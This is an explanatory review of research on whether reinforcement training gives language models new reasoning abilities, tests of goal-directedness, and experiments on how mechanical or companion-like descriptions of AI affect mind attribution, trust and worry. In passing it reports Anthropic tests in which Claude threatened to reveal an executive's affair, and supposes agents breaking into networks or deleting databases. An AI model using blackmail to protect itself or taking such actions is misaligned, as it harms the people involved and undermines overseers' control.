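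1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The starting model in the worked example would succeed only 1% of the time with one attempt, but 92% of the time with 256.

The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models overtook them in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one set of problems, a starting model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read the successful solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that the starting model almost always got wrong, and found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of the problems. They concluded that this kind of training makes a model find solutions more reliably but does not give it new ways of reasoning.

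Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern with far more attempts, sometimes over 16,000 per problem. One trained model solved 48 problems that its starting model had never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model could. On difficult graph-colouring puzzles, another trained model succeeded on its first attempt 96% of the time, compared with 12% for its starting model. After 2,048 attempts, both had solved every puzzle.

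Later work has challenged the conclusion more than the measurements. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that losses on some problems hide real gains on others. During training, the model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If just one succeeds, the estimated chance of success per attempt is 1 in 8, which makes at least one success in 256 attempts practically certain. Further training on that problem cannot improve the 256-attempt score, but it does make the model's answers less varied, which can leave the model unable to solve other problems.

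Chen and colleagues tracked the problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. A model with a 1 in 500 chance of solving a problem would still fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time, so a few of these apparent gains could be luck. Their second experiment is more convincing because, when they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, the 256-attempt score rose above the starting model's on the harder tests. They used a single set of training problems and models of about 7 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

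A model has trouble learning from problems it always fails. In a common training method, the software compares each attempt with the average of its group, so a group of equal failures gives it nothing to reinforce. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by first showing the model a few solutions from a stronger teacher. Across five models, the score with 256 attempts per problem rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The teacher's solutions contributed to that gain, so it doesn't show what reinforcement can do alone.

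Results also depend on the task. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that reads images never solved certain mazes in 512 attempts, but after training it solved about 10% of mazes with two turns. *OMEGA* (2025) found that training greatly improved separate mathematical skills, but the models usually failed to combine them, and their scores stayed near zero when a problem needed a new strategy. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned to solve longer chains of problems only if they had already seen examples of shorter chains, although an earlier study had found that reinforcement could teach such combinations without those examples.

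Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement improves individual steps that a model can already perform, and that this makes long solutions feasible. If a solution has 50 steps and each succeeds 70% of the time, the whole solution succeeds about once in 55 million attempts. Raising each step to 95% makes it succeed about 8% of the time. The model can then solve a problem it would almost never have solved before, although it has only become more reliable at steps it could already perform.

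Yue and colleagues suggested that training in which a model interacts with its surroundings might go further. Zhai and colleagues tested an agent with a search tool on 100 questions like the one about the film director. With 64 attempts at each question, the agent trained by reinforcement answered 81 and the starting model 77. The trained agent answered five questions that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model answered. If the training had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time, so the result is only suggestive. With a single attempt, the trained agent did slightly worse than the starting model. Zhai and colleagues attribute the gains to reweighting strategies the starting model already had.

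These findings all come from fairly small models, and companies may train their largest ones differently. But even if Yue and colleagues are completely right, their result offers little reassurance about agents, because an agent's first attempt at a task can have real effects. If training raises an agent's chance of breaking into a company's network on its first attempt from 1% to 60%, the company is in much greater danger, even though the starting model could also have managed it with 256 tries.

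### Tests of goal-directedness

A skilled system is more of a concern if it also uses its skills consistently to reach a goal. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this separately from skill. They define goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use its capabilities in pursuit of a given goal. If an agent can measure objects accurately when asked, but guesses their sizes when building a tower, a low tower would reflect poor use of its abilities, not a lack of them. They tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed.

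A successor, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), changes an agent's surroundings in controlled ways. An agent that pursues a goal should cope with changes that leave the task equally difficult, and this one did. It also coped with tasks that required reaching an intermediate goal first. But its performance was affected by harder tasks and by objects that looked like goals but were irrelevant to the task. That fits the earlier suggestion that a system playing a role should be easy to distract. The researchers also used probes to look for information about the goal inside the model, because you can't always tell from behaviour alone whether an agent has no goal or is just bad at reaching it.

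In these studies, "willingness" measures performance, so a high score would not mean that the agent wants anything. An agent with a low score is not necessarily safe, because one that pursues its goal only half the time can still delete a database.

### The reply that reinforcement only reweights text

A defender of the parrot description can accept nearly all of this evidence. In the formula for the best possible model, reinforcement multiplies probabilities that the starting model already had. Korbak and colleagues argue that "reinforcement learning" is a poor way to think about the process. They compare it to updating a belief, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A deflationist can build on this account, although Korbak and colleagues were not trying to deflate anything. If the starting model learned its text from people who had intentions, and reinforcement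 only makes some of that text more frequent, then no step in the process has created an intention.

This reply is good as a point about minds. Salvaggio explains why OpenAI's agents kept searching without appealing to intention, so anyone who says that they also intended to succeed needs further evidence. But the reply does not prove that intention is absent. The formula gives the probability of each response and does not specify what happens inside the model to produce it. Alexander made a similar argument about training objectives in general.

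Reweighting is no limit on behaviour, however. Imagine any set of response probabilities q(y) that a developer might want, including those of a system that cheats whenever it can. If the reward is

r(y) = β ln[q(y)/p₀(y)]

then the formula gives exactly q(y). This works for every response to which the starting model gives some probability, however small, and that includes practically everything. In real training a model can only learn from the responses it happens to produce, so the starting model does matter. Wu and colleagues think it unlikely, for instance, that reinforcement could turn GPT-2 into an advanced reasoner. But this is a limit on what training can find, and developers can shift it with a better starting model, a teacher or more attempts.

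The phrase "it just predicts the next token" makes three claims, about a model's mechanism, behaviour and mind. The claim about mechanism is still true if "predicts" means assigning probabilities and "just" is left out, but the phrase is out of date as an account of what developers train the models to do. The claim about behaviour fails because the same description fits the model that solves a problem 1% of the time and the one that solves it 60% of the time. To tell such systems apart, we need to know what the training rewarded and, as Lin recommends, which tools and settings the finished system uses. The claim about mind is still open, because none of these experiments tested whether a model understands or intends anything.

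## Do mechanical descriptions make people attribute less mind to models?

People who worry that users see minds in chatbots often recommend explaining how chatbots work. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks, repeats Shanahan's advice to step back from the conversation occasionally and recall what the system actually does. The advice assumes that knowing the mechanism reduces mind attribution, the degree to which people believe a thing can intend, remember or feel. Experiments with chatbots and robots suggest that explaining the mechanism usually has little effect on these beliefs, but that plainly stating what the system lacks can change them.

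### Three videos about language models

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of describing language models. In November 2024, the researchers used Prolific to recruit American adults who had no background in computing and said they knew little about AI. They randomly assigned each person to watch one of three short videos or no video.

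The machine video explains next-word prediction with the unfinished sentence "My favorite summer activity is going to the...", which a model might continue with "beach". The tool video describes what models are useful for and how to write clear instructions. The companion video presents models as social partners and compares talking to one with talking to a close friend who "truly cares about you". All three videos are under five minutes long and have the same outline and narrator.

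Participants then rated how capable current language models are of 40 things, such as doing computations, having intentions and feeling tired, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly capable). The paper reports 470 participants, but its four group sizes (118, 116, 116 and 117) add up to 467. Its table of participants' ages accounts for all 470, so one of the group sizes is probably wrong, though an error of three people is too small to affect the results.

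The researchers sorted the capacities into three categories according to which ones received similar patterns of ratings.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Companion video | Other three groups together |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each. The overall rise remained when the researchers excluded five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers were not just repeating what they had heard.

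The machine video did not detectably lower the ratings. People who saw no video gave an average of 2.44, and the published averages imply about 2.38 for the machine and tool groups combined. The margin of error for comparing two groups of this size is roughly 0.2 points, so the 0.06 difference could easily be chance, but the study could also have missed a small fall.

The machine video did change other answers. Its viewers felt more positive about language models than people who saw no video (4.98 against 4.48 out of 7), and more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70). Perhaps people like a technology better once someone has explained it. People can also feel positive about a model without thinking it is safe. Separate research, such as *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), has studied how wording affects wider opinions.

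Viewers of the companion video saw more mind in the models but trusted the models' output less than viewers of the tool video did (4.31 against 4.77).

### Why the ratings rose but did not fall

Part of the explanation is that many ratings could hardly go lower. Ratings for emotional capacities averaged 1.75 across all the groups, on a scale that starts at 1. This category also includes having intentions, holding beliefs and having free will. Most participants therefore already doubted that language models intend anything, so there was little belief for the machine video to reduce.

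Other research confirms that people attribute little mind to models to begin with. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 Americans about 26 things, including animals, objects and AI systems. Participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock.

An average can still hide a minority who attribute much more mind to models. Ladak and colleagues cite a national survey in which 10% of Americans believed that ChatGPT was sentient. Suppose a tenth of the viewers had rated models at 5 for emotional capacities and the machine video brought them down to 3. The average would fall by only 0.2, which a study of this size could easily miss.

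The machine video did not lower cognitive ratings either, although they averaged 4.60 and had plenty of room to fall. This is probably because a mechanical explanation is compatible with most of these capacities. Learning that a model calculates a probability for every word gives viewers no reason to think it worse at doing computations. Some viewers may even have been impressed, if they had previously imagined a database or a script, as two-thirds of the adults in the poll that Mishra analysed did. If some viewers raised their ratings while others lowered theirs, the average would stay the same.

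### Whether the machine video was deflationary

Chen and colleagues summarise the machine message as the claim that language models are engineered systems with complex internal mechanics "(and no more)". The script is less deflationary than this summary. At its most deflationary, the narrator tells viewers that models "simply predict what word comes next" and are "computer programs". The narrator never says that models lack understanding, and calls one stage "context understanding". To explain attention, the narrator asks viewers how they would complete the sentence about summer, and adds that attention in a model works similarly. A quiz question after the video also refers to how models "understand the context of a sentence".

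The video is therefore a mechanistic description with a slightly deflationary tone and some words normally used for people. A study that uses it can't show how people respond to being told "it's just autocomplete, it doesn't understand anything."

The one-way effect could mean that beliefs about minds are easier to raise than to lower, but people may instead be responding mainly to explicit claims about minds. The companion video makes such claims, calling models "social and intelligent beings", whereas the machine video makes hardly any. Researchers could separate these explanations by adding a version of the machine video that ends with the claim that the model understands nothing and wants nothing.

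### Robots and explicit denials

Experiments with robots come closer to that test, although many of the participants were children. *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 144 Dutch children aged eight or nine. Each child spent about 12 minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot that played a guessing game, told a story and danced. The robot said the same things to every child, but an adult interrupted 14 times. With half the children, the adult made remarks that had nothing to do with robots, for example that fairy tales often feature dragons and wizards. The adult told the other half that the robot lacked human capacities such as intelligence, self-consciousness and emotions.

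Children in the second group found the robot less alive, less human-like and less similar to themselves, and felt less strongly that another person was there. They also trusted it less, though they felt just as close to it.

Three earlier studies that van Straten and colleagues review had found no such effect. In one, children still attributed feelings and free will to a robot after watching someone program it and hearing how it worked. In another, it made no difference whether adults introduced the robot as a machine or as a friend. In the third, children felt the same companionship after learning about the robot's technology and controlling it themselves. Van Straten and colleagues suggest that children see no contradiction in a robot having a mind even though people built and control it. If so, learning how a robot works doesn't tell them whether it has a mind.

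The 2020 experiment tested denial together with some description of the mechanism. After the robot told its story, for instance, the adult explained that someone had put the story into Nao's computer beforehand. The study therefore shows that the combination works, but not how much each part contributed.

Some facts about mechanism seem to matter by themselves. In another experiment with 168 children, van Straten, Peter and Kühne told some of them that a person was operating the robot by remote control. These children saw the robot as less autonomous and less human-like, but no less alive. A hidden operator explains the robot's clever replies without requiring the robot to have a mind. Next-word prediction gives people no such alternative explanation, which may be why hearing about it changes their views so little.

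Claims that a machine has a mind also affect how people see it. According to *The Minds That Matter*, children considered a robot more similar to humans when it was described as having even one kind of human-like mind, whether thinking, feeling or bodily experience.

Descriptions of a robot's mind also affect how much mind adults attribute to it, at least on a screen. In *A Robot by Any Other Frame*, Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues (2020) showed 77 people online a picture of the robot Nao with a text that suggested it had either a lot of mind or very little. The average rating of the robot's mental capacities was 2.79 out of 5 with the first text and 2.14 with the second. Nobody read a neutral text, so it is unclear whether the first text raised the ratings, the second lowered them, or both.

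The difference disappeared when Wallkötter and colleagues combined the descriptions with different robot behaviour and had people solve a puzzle with a real robot. People's own observations may outweigh one short description. The Dutch children also met a real robot, but an adult kept repeating the message while they played.

### How people used faulty answers

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to new participants and analyzed responses from 604 of them. This time they asked about ten capacities and also observed how people used a chatbot's answers. Again, the companion video raised mind attribution and the machine video left it much the same.

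Overall, ratings of the five cognitive capacities were lower than in the first study (5.22 against 5.58). Chen and colleagues suggest this was because people had become more familiar with the technology. But the researchers also screened the two samples differently, by knowledge of AI in the first study and by how often people used it in the second. In a survey of 300 Americans reported by the University of Waterloo, people who used ChatGPT more were more likely to attribute consciousness to it. This doesn't directly contradict the familiarity explanation, since consciousness is not a cognitive capacity like doing computations, and people may use ChatGPT more because they see a mind in it.

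The effect of experience probably depends on how well the system performs. Ladak and colleagues cite a study in which people attributed more mind to ChatGPT after seeing three of its replies. In Chen and colleagues' second study, people used answers from Theta, a fictitious system that the researchers had deliberately made unreliable. Among viewers of the companion video, those who had already worked with Theta gave lower cognitive ratings than those who had not (5.41 against 5.83). Viewers of the tool video showed a similar difference. The differences emerged only when the researchers looked at each group separately, so they may be partly due to chance.

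Learning about a system's limits may also affect trust more than learning how it works. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who acted out a language model's training rated their own knowledge of AI higher than a comparison group did. Their trust in AI fell by 0.43 points, but the comparison group's also fell, by 0.37, perhaps because both activities covered what AI gets wrong.

Participants answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, and saw Theta's answer to each. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half of its explanations contradicted themselves. According to one explanation, people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, but the Jamaican government had completely banned diving there. Chen and colleagues measured reliance by how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

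| Agreement with Theta | Machine video | All participants |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent explanation | 87% | 85% |
| Contradictory explanation | 57% | 62% |

Across all the questions, the video made no clear difference, with agreement between 74% and 77% in every group. But viewers of the machine video responded more cautiously to a contradiction than the others did, even though they didn't attribute less mind to the models. Perhaps learning how a model selects words led them to see contradictions as a warning sign instead of a slip. More generally, people who rated the models' cognitive capacities higher relied on Theta more, while ratings of emotional capacities showed no such link.

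This gives some support to people who use mechanical descriptions as warnings, but the benefit was narrow. Contradictory explanations came with correct answers as often as with wrong ones, so rejecting them would not improve accuracy. Overall, participants were right about 45% of the time whether or not Theta contradicted itself. Viewers of the machine video also accepted 87% of the consistent answers, half of which were wrong. Even if they accepted every correct one, they must have accepted about three-quarters of the wrong ones. Bender and her co-authors warned in 2021 about fluent text that hides an error, and the machine video seems to have done little to protect people from it.

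## Do the descriptions change how much people worry about AI?

Replacing human-like words about AI with plainer ones seems to have little immediate effect on how much people worry about it. Texts that make different claims about AI, for example that it acts independently, can change people's views in a single sitting. No published experiment seems to have measured how worried people are after reading that a language model is "just autocomplete" or a "stochastic parrot", so any conclusion about those phrases has to come from experiments with other wording.

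### The same articles in two vocabularies

The most direct test of wording is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, by Betty Li Hou and three colleagues. Between January and May 2026, they recruited Americans with no background in computer science through Prolific. Each person answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. The researchers kept 815 of the 900 responses, discarding those from people who got fewer than seven of nine reading questions right.

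Two groups read about language models and two about recommendation systems, which suggest products or videos. In each pair, one group read a version with human-like wording and the other a plain version. The language-model articles were an explainer by the internet company Cloudflare, a feature from the magazine *MIT Technology Review* and OpenAI's announcement of its model o1-preview.

The researchers edited each article in two ways. They changed the verbs, so that a model either "thinks about" a problem or "processes" it. They also changed who was acting, so that either the model performs a task or people use the model to perform it.

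| Subject | Human-like version | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| A model that suddenly learns to add | It has "an epiphany, as if a lightbulb had switched on" | Its accuracy is low "before all of a sudden improving" |
| What nobody fully understands | "how they think and make the decisions they do" | "the mechanisms behind them" |
| Why it matters to understand models | It is a step towards "controlling future models" | It is a step towards "improving the reliability of future models" |

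The versions in the last row differ in substance as well as wording, because control and reliability are different concerns. If this difference influenced anyone, it should have made the human-like version more alarming.

The plain version is mechanistic but not deflationary. It never says that a model is only autocomplete, and it tells readers that language models have an "astonishing capacity for generalization", that nobody fully understands them and that the technology carries "formidable" risks. It also says that the patterns in a model "are not simply encoded and applied", which comes close to denying the deflationary claim.

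The questions covered five subjects:

- who is most responsible when AI contributes to harm: the user, the developer or the AI system itself
- whether people might lose control of AI
- whether AI will replace doctors, teachers, other experts and human company
- how far testing can make AI safe
- whether AI is good or bad for society overall

A fifth group of 97 people read unedited articles about the dangers of AI. One was an overview of catastrophic risks, and another reported the warnings of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton after he left Google. The third described Anthropic's tests in which its model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. Hou and her colleagues included this group to check whether one reading session could change anyone's answers.

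### Weighing the evidence for no effect

A conventional significance test cannot show that wording has no effect, because a study that is too small also produces insignificant results. Hou and colleagues therefore calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 7 in favour of no effect means the data are seven times as likely if wording makes no difference as if it makes some difference. The researchers treated values below 3 as inconclusive, values from 3 to 10 as moderate evidence and values above 10 as strong evidence.

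The hypothesis that wording matters also has to specify how large its effect might be. The researchers assumed a bell curve of possible effects, centred on zero, with a standard deviation τ of 0.5 points for questions with a five-point scale. For an assumption of this kind, the Bayes factor in favour of no effect is approximately

√(1 + τ²/s²) × exp[−(z²/2) × τ²/(τ² + s²)]

Here s is the standard error of the measured difference between two groups, and z is that difference divided by s. The first factor grows as the measurement becomes more precise, and the second shrinks as the measured difference moves away from zero.

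On loss of control, for example, the two groups that read about language models differed by about 0.12 points. The published p-value implies z is about 1.55 and s is about 0.08. The formula gives 6.3 × 0.31, or about 2, close to the published 1.94.

The next table shows the published Bayes factors for six of the 13 measures that the researchers derived from the answers.

| Measure | Wording, both technologies | Wording, language models only | Danger articles, before and after |
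|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 7.14 for no effect | 1.94 (inconclusive) | 1.47 (inconclusive) |
| Safety testing | 7.96 for no effect | 3.08 for no effect | 36.87 for a change |
| Effect on society | 8.21 for no effect | 6.64 for no effect | 147,324 for a change |
| Replacement of people, overall | 9.17 for no effect | 3.28 for no effect | 7.01 for no change |
| Developer's responsibility | 6.36 for no effect | 4.91 for no effect | 3.27 for no change |
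| Whether AI will match teachers | 1.78 (inconclusive) | 1.60 (inconclusive) | 1.80 (inconclusive) |

With both technologies combined, 12 of the 13 measures gave moderate evidence that wording made no difference. The exception was the measure of whether AI will be as good as human teachers. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on seven measures and was inconclusive on six.

The danger articles, by contrast, clearly changed some opinions. Among their readers, ratings of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points on the five-point scale, while they rose slightly in the other four groups. Confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points among the same readers and rose in every other group. This shows that one reading session could change people's opinions. But articles about blackmail and catastrophe are a much stronger intervention than a change of verbs, so this result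 doesn't show that the study could detect a small effect.

Participants also described a picture of a conversation with a chatbot before and after reading, and a language model counted the human-like phrases in their descriptions. The researchers claim "strong evidence" that people used more of these phrases after the danger articles, but they report a Bayes factor of 2.671, which is weak evidence by their own thresholds. In the next paragraph, they call a factor of 2.893 weak. Unless 2.671 is a misprint, this finding is much less certain than they suggest.

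### Why loss of control is still unclear

Piper and Aaronson expect people who think AI is only autocomplete to dismiss the danger of losing control of it. Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after the reading, so their results are hardest to interpret for this danger. The earlier statements were mild, such as that AI can influence people's opinions, while the later ones were more drastic, such as that people may be unable to turn off a sufficiently advanced system. Average agreement fell in every group.

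| Articles | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 3.17 | 2.88 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain wording | 3.23 | 2.81 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 3.19 | 2.44 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 3.18 | 2.49 | −0.69 |
| Dangers of AI | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 |

The danger articles may therefore have made people more worried about losing control despite the inconclusive result, because the harder questions could have hidden the increase. Comparing the groups after reading avoids this problem, since everyone then answered the same questions. In that comparison, readers of the danger articles were the most worried and readers of the recommendation articles were the least.

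The subject of the articles mattered more than their wording. Agreement fell by about 0.35 points among people who read about language models and by 0.72 among those who read about recommendation systems. Judging by the published p-values, this gap is roughly six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The language-model articles discussed risks and unexplained behaviour, which may partly explain the gap. People who had just read about film recommendations may also have been thinking of those systems when they considered whether anyone could turn AI off.

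Wording may still have had a small effect. Among readers of the language-model articles, agreement fell by 0.12 points less with human-like wording, the expected direction if such wording makes AI seem harder to control. For recommendation systems, the difference was 0.06 points in the opposite direction. These differences partly cancel when the results for both technologies are combined, so the Bayes factor of 7.14 for no effect is weak evidence about language models in particular.

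### How small an effect the study could have missed

The power of a study is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. With groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the smallest effect that a conventional test would detect 80% of the time is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

measured in standard deviations. The two language-model groups had 175 and 162 people, which gives 0.31. Combining both technologies gives groups of 366 and 352 and lowers the figure to 0.21.

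The 0.12-point difference on loss of control is about 0.17 standard deviations. If that were the true effect, a study with groups of 175 and 162 would detect it only about a third of the time. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile of worry to the 54th. Researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group to detect an effect that small reliably.

The groups may also have differed for reasons unrelated to wording. The reading test excluded 38 of the 200 people who read the plain language-model articles and 25 of the 200 who read the human-like ones. Before reading, the people who remained in the plain group already rated AI's effect on society lower than those in the human-like group, at 1.84 compared with 2.20. Measuring how far each person's answers changed reduces this problem but may not remove it.

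Hou and colleagues point out that small effects could matter if they reach millions of people or build up over time. Their participants read for one session, whereas someone who follows the news may hear the same description for years. But repetition could also make people stop noticing a phrase, so an effect too small to detect in one session might not grow with more exposure.

### Claims that an AI is autonomous or can feel

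In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) varied what a description claimed about an AI rather than its vocabulary. They ran four experiments with 2,702 participants. Each person read a short description of an AI that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. The researchers defined autonomy as the capacity to govern oneself and sentience as the capacity to sense and feel.

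Describing an AI as autonomous made people see AI in general as more threatening. Describing it as sentient did not consistently change perceived threat, but it had a larger effect than autonomy on how much mind people attributed to the AI and how much moral consideration they thought AI deserved. People therefore seem to worry more about an AI that acts independently than about one that has feelings.

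If denials work in a similar way, telling people that a language model feels nothing would do little to reassure them, but telling them that it acts only on a person's instructions might do more. The effect of "It's just autocomplete" is hard to predict because the phrase can suggest both.

Participants who read that an AI was sentient also saw it as more autonomous, and this effect was stronger than the effect of reading about autonomy on perceived sentience. Denying that an AI has feelings could therefore make it seem less able to act independently, and so less threatening. However, opposite descriptions may not have opposite effects. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, calling models companions led people to attribute more of a mind to them, but explaining how the models work did not lead people to attribute less.

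Descriptions of autonomy made people feel more threatened, but did not make them want stricter rules or change which AI policies they supported.

These results also suggest why two accurate descriptions of the same agent could worry people to different degrees. "It can send emails without asking you first" would probably worry people more than "It predicts the next token", which leaves out the agent's tools. The email description tells people what the agent may do, and it uses no human-like words for the agent's inner workings.

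### Machine-like wording and trust

Other researchers have measured trust instead of worry. In one study, published in 2024, Bender, Inie and two colleagues asked 954 people which of two fictitious systems they would be more likely to trust. According to Hou and colleagues, human-like language had no overall effect, although the results suggested that it might matter for some technologies or wordings. That result doesn't affect Bender's other reasons for preferring plainer words.

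In one German experiment, machine-like wording increased trust. Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication With and About AI*, gave 862 people a news article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors. Some versions of the article emphasised progress and others emphasised risks. The versions also differed in whether they presented the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or as neither.

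The precise and objective wording raised trust by 0.48 points on a seven-point scale, compared with neutral wording, among people who read the risk version, but made no difference among those who read the progress version. The researchers suggest that machine-like wording may reassure readers when the rest of an article is worrying. It seems to work partly by reminding people that machines are systematic and accurate.

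This wording praised the chatbot for being a machine, so it was very different from "just statistics". Still, the result counts against the assumption that making AI sound mechanical will make people trust it less. Some readers may associate machines, such as calculators, with reliability and miss the warning that a language model can give a false answer.

The effect did not appear when people used a chatbot themselves. In a second experiment, 868 participants talked to either Kai, who had a human picture and a friendly manner, or InfoBot, which had a picture of a computer chip and a concise style. They trusted the two about equally. Before the conversation, they had read an article about AI and labour shortages that emphasised either risks or progress, and those who read the risk version were more afraid. The main analysis tested whether this framing affected fear, but not whether machine-like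 wording did.

Some participants may not have read the questions carefully. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who gave identical answers throughout more than one block of questions, but that would have removed about three-quarters of the sample in each experiment. They relaxed the rule before analysing the data.

### The closest test of a deflationary message

*Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the FrameWorks Institute's guide for campaigners, comes closer to testing a deflationary message. The institute is an American organisation that studies how to present social issues to the public. The guide recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and adding that AI "isn't aware or conscious like humans are". This definition presents AI as a mechanism without a mind, although it doesn't use the words "only" or "just".

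Some participants in the institute's research had said that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over society. After reading that AI has no consciousness, they were "seemingly reassured" and began to talk about it as a technology that people can control. Critics of deflationary language worry about this inference from a claim about AI's mind to a conclusion about its behaviour.

However, the evidence for it is weak. It comes from six online discussions, with six people each, that FrameWorks Institute held in August 2023, and from its interviews with 50 people in August 2024 (*Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI*, 2026). Participants in a discussion can influence one another. In the interviews, the definition opened a longer message about subjects such as powerful companies or biased data, so it is unclear which part reassured people.

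The institute also regards fear of an AI takeover as a misconception that distracts from bias and inequality. Its researchers may therefore have been quick to assume that people who became less worried had come to understand AI better.

An earlier survey tested five definitions of AI on 250 people, who answered the same nine questions before and after reading one of the definitions. The institute reports that participants' understanding improved, and that two definitions were best at reducing the idea that AI is sentient or conscious. One stated that AI is not conscious, while the other only described it as a process for identifying patterns. Because everyone read a definition, some of the improvement could have come from answering the questions twice. None of the questions was about harm from a takeover.

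Between July 2022 and March 2023, the institute ran larger experiments with 7,867 American adults, in which some participants read no message. Again, the institute didn't ask about a takeover, and the closest questions were about whether AI can work without people. Two of the messages said that AI has no awareness and then explained how people design, test and use it. They reduced agreement that AI doesn't need humans by about 4% and 6%, but only one of those reductions was statistically significant by the usual standard.

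A similar description also served as a warning, as the parrot comparison did in the 2021 paper. One message described AI as a pattern-identifying process that cannot recognise bias and therefore amplifies society's biases. It led to about 4% less agreement that AI is unbiased.

The FrameWorks Institute warns that saying only that AI lacks human awareness could backfire, because people might conclude that a system without human weaknesses is objective and free of errors. It therefore advises campaigners to also explain that people choose the data, which can be biased.

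## Do people who deny that models understand see less risk?

No published survey seems to show whether people who deny that language models understand language also worry less about AI. Researchers have asked specialists about understanding and about catastrophe, even in the same questionnaire, but have reported the answers separately. The published figures are consistent with a moderate link in either direction. Specialists' views on risk are more clearly linked to their beliefs about whether AI will have goals of its own and whether people could switch it off.

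### Two answers from the same researchers

The most relevant survey is *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), which polled people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. It ran in May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT's release. Of the 480 people who completed it, the analysis covers the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers in the field's main publications in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who qualified. Americans made up 58% of the sample, and researchers in Asia were under-represented.

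In the survey by Michael and his co-authors, 51% agreed that a text-only model could in principle "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense", and 36% agreed that "decisions made by AI or machine learning systems" could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". These percentages leave out the minority who declined to take a side. The survey offered no neutral option and "weakly agree" counted as agreement, so some of the 51% may have leaned only slightly towards yes.

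Agreement rose to 67% when the statement about understanding concerned models that also learn from images and other data. At least about 16% of respondents must therefore have objected only to learning from text alone, which is roughly Bender and Koller's position.

### What the totals allow

It is tempting to assume that the 36% who thought a catastrophe plausible came mainly from the 51% who thought models could understand. The totals don't show this. Let u be the share who grant understanding, c the share who think a catastrophe plausible and b the share who hold both views. Then b can lie anywhere in the range

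max(0, u + c − 1) ≤ b ≤ min(u, c)

With u = 0.51 and c = 0.36, b can be anything from 0 to 0.36. Dividing b by 0.51 shows that between 0% and 71% of those who agree that models understand also think a catastrophe is plausible. Each row of the table is consistent with the published totals.

| Share holding both views | Catastrophe plausible, among those who grant understanding | Catastrophe plausible, among those who deny it |
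|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 73% |
| 18% | 36% | 36% |
| 36% | 71% | 0% |

In the top row, everyone who fears a catastrophe denies that models could understand. In the bottom row, everyone who fears one grants it.

To choose between the rows, we need the answers broken down by group. Michael and colleagues don't give this breakdown for understanding, but they do for a different pair of questions. Among respondents who expected NLP research to have a good effect on the world in future, 32% thought a catastrophe plausible, compared with 60% of those who did not.

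It does contain a clue. The researchers calculated the correlation between every pair of answers, on a scale from −1 to 1. They show the one between understanding and catastrophe only as a coloured square in a chart, without a number. But they also list the 20 strongest correlations between questions from different parts of the survey. The weakest on the list is 0.28, and this pair is not there, so its correlation must lie between about −0.28 and 0.28. For two yes-or-no answers, the correlation is

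φ = (b − uc) / √[u(1 − u)c(1 − c)]

If φ is 0.28, b is about 0.25, and 49% of those who grant understanding think a catastrophe plausible, against 22% of those who deny it. If φ is −0.28, the figures are 23% of those who grant understanding and 50% of those who deny it. This is an approximation, because the researchers ranked five levels of answer instead of two. Still, it narrows the range for those who grant understanding from 0–71% to roughly 23–49%, and rules out the extreme rows of the table.

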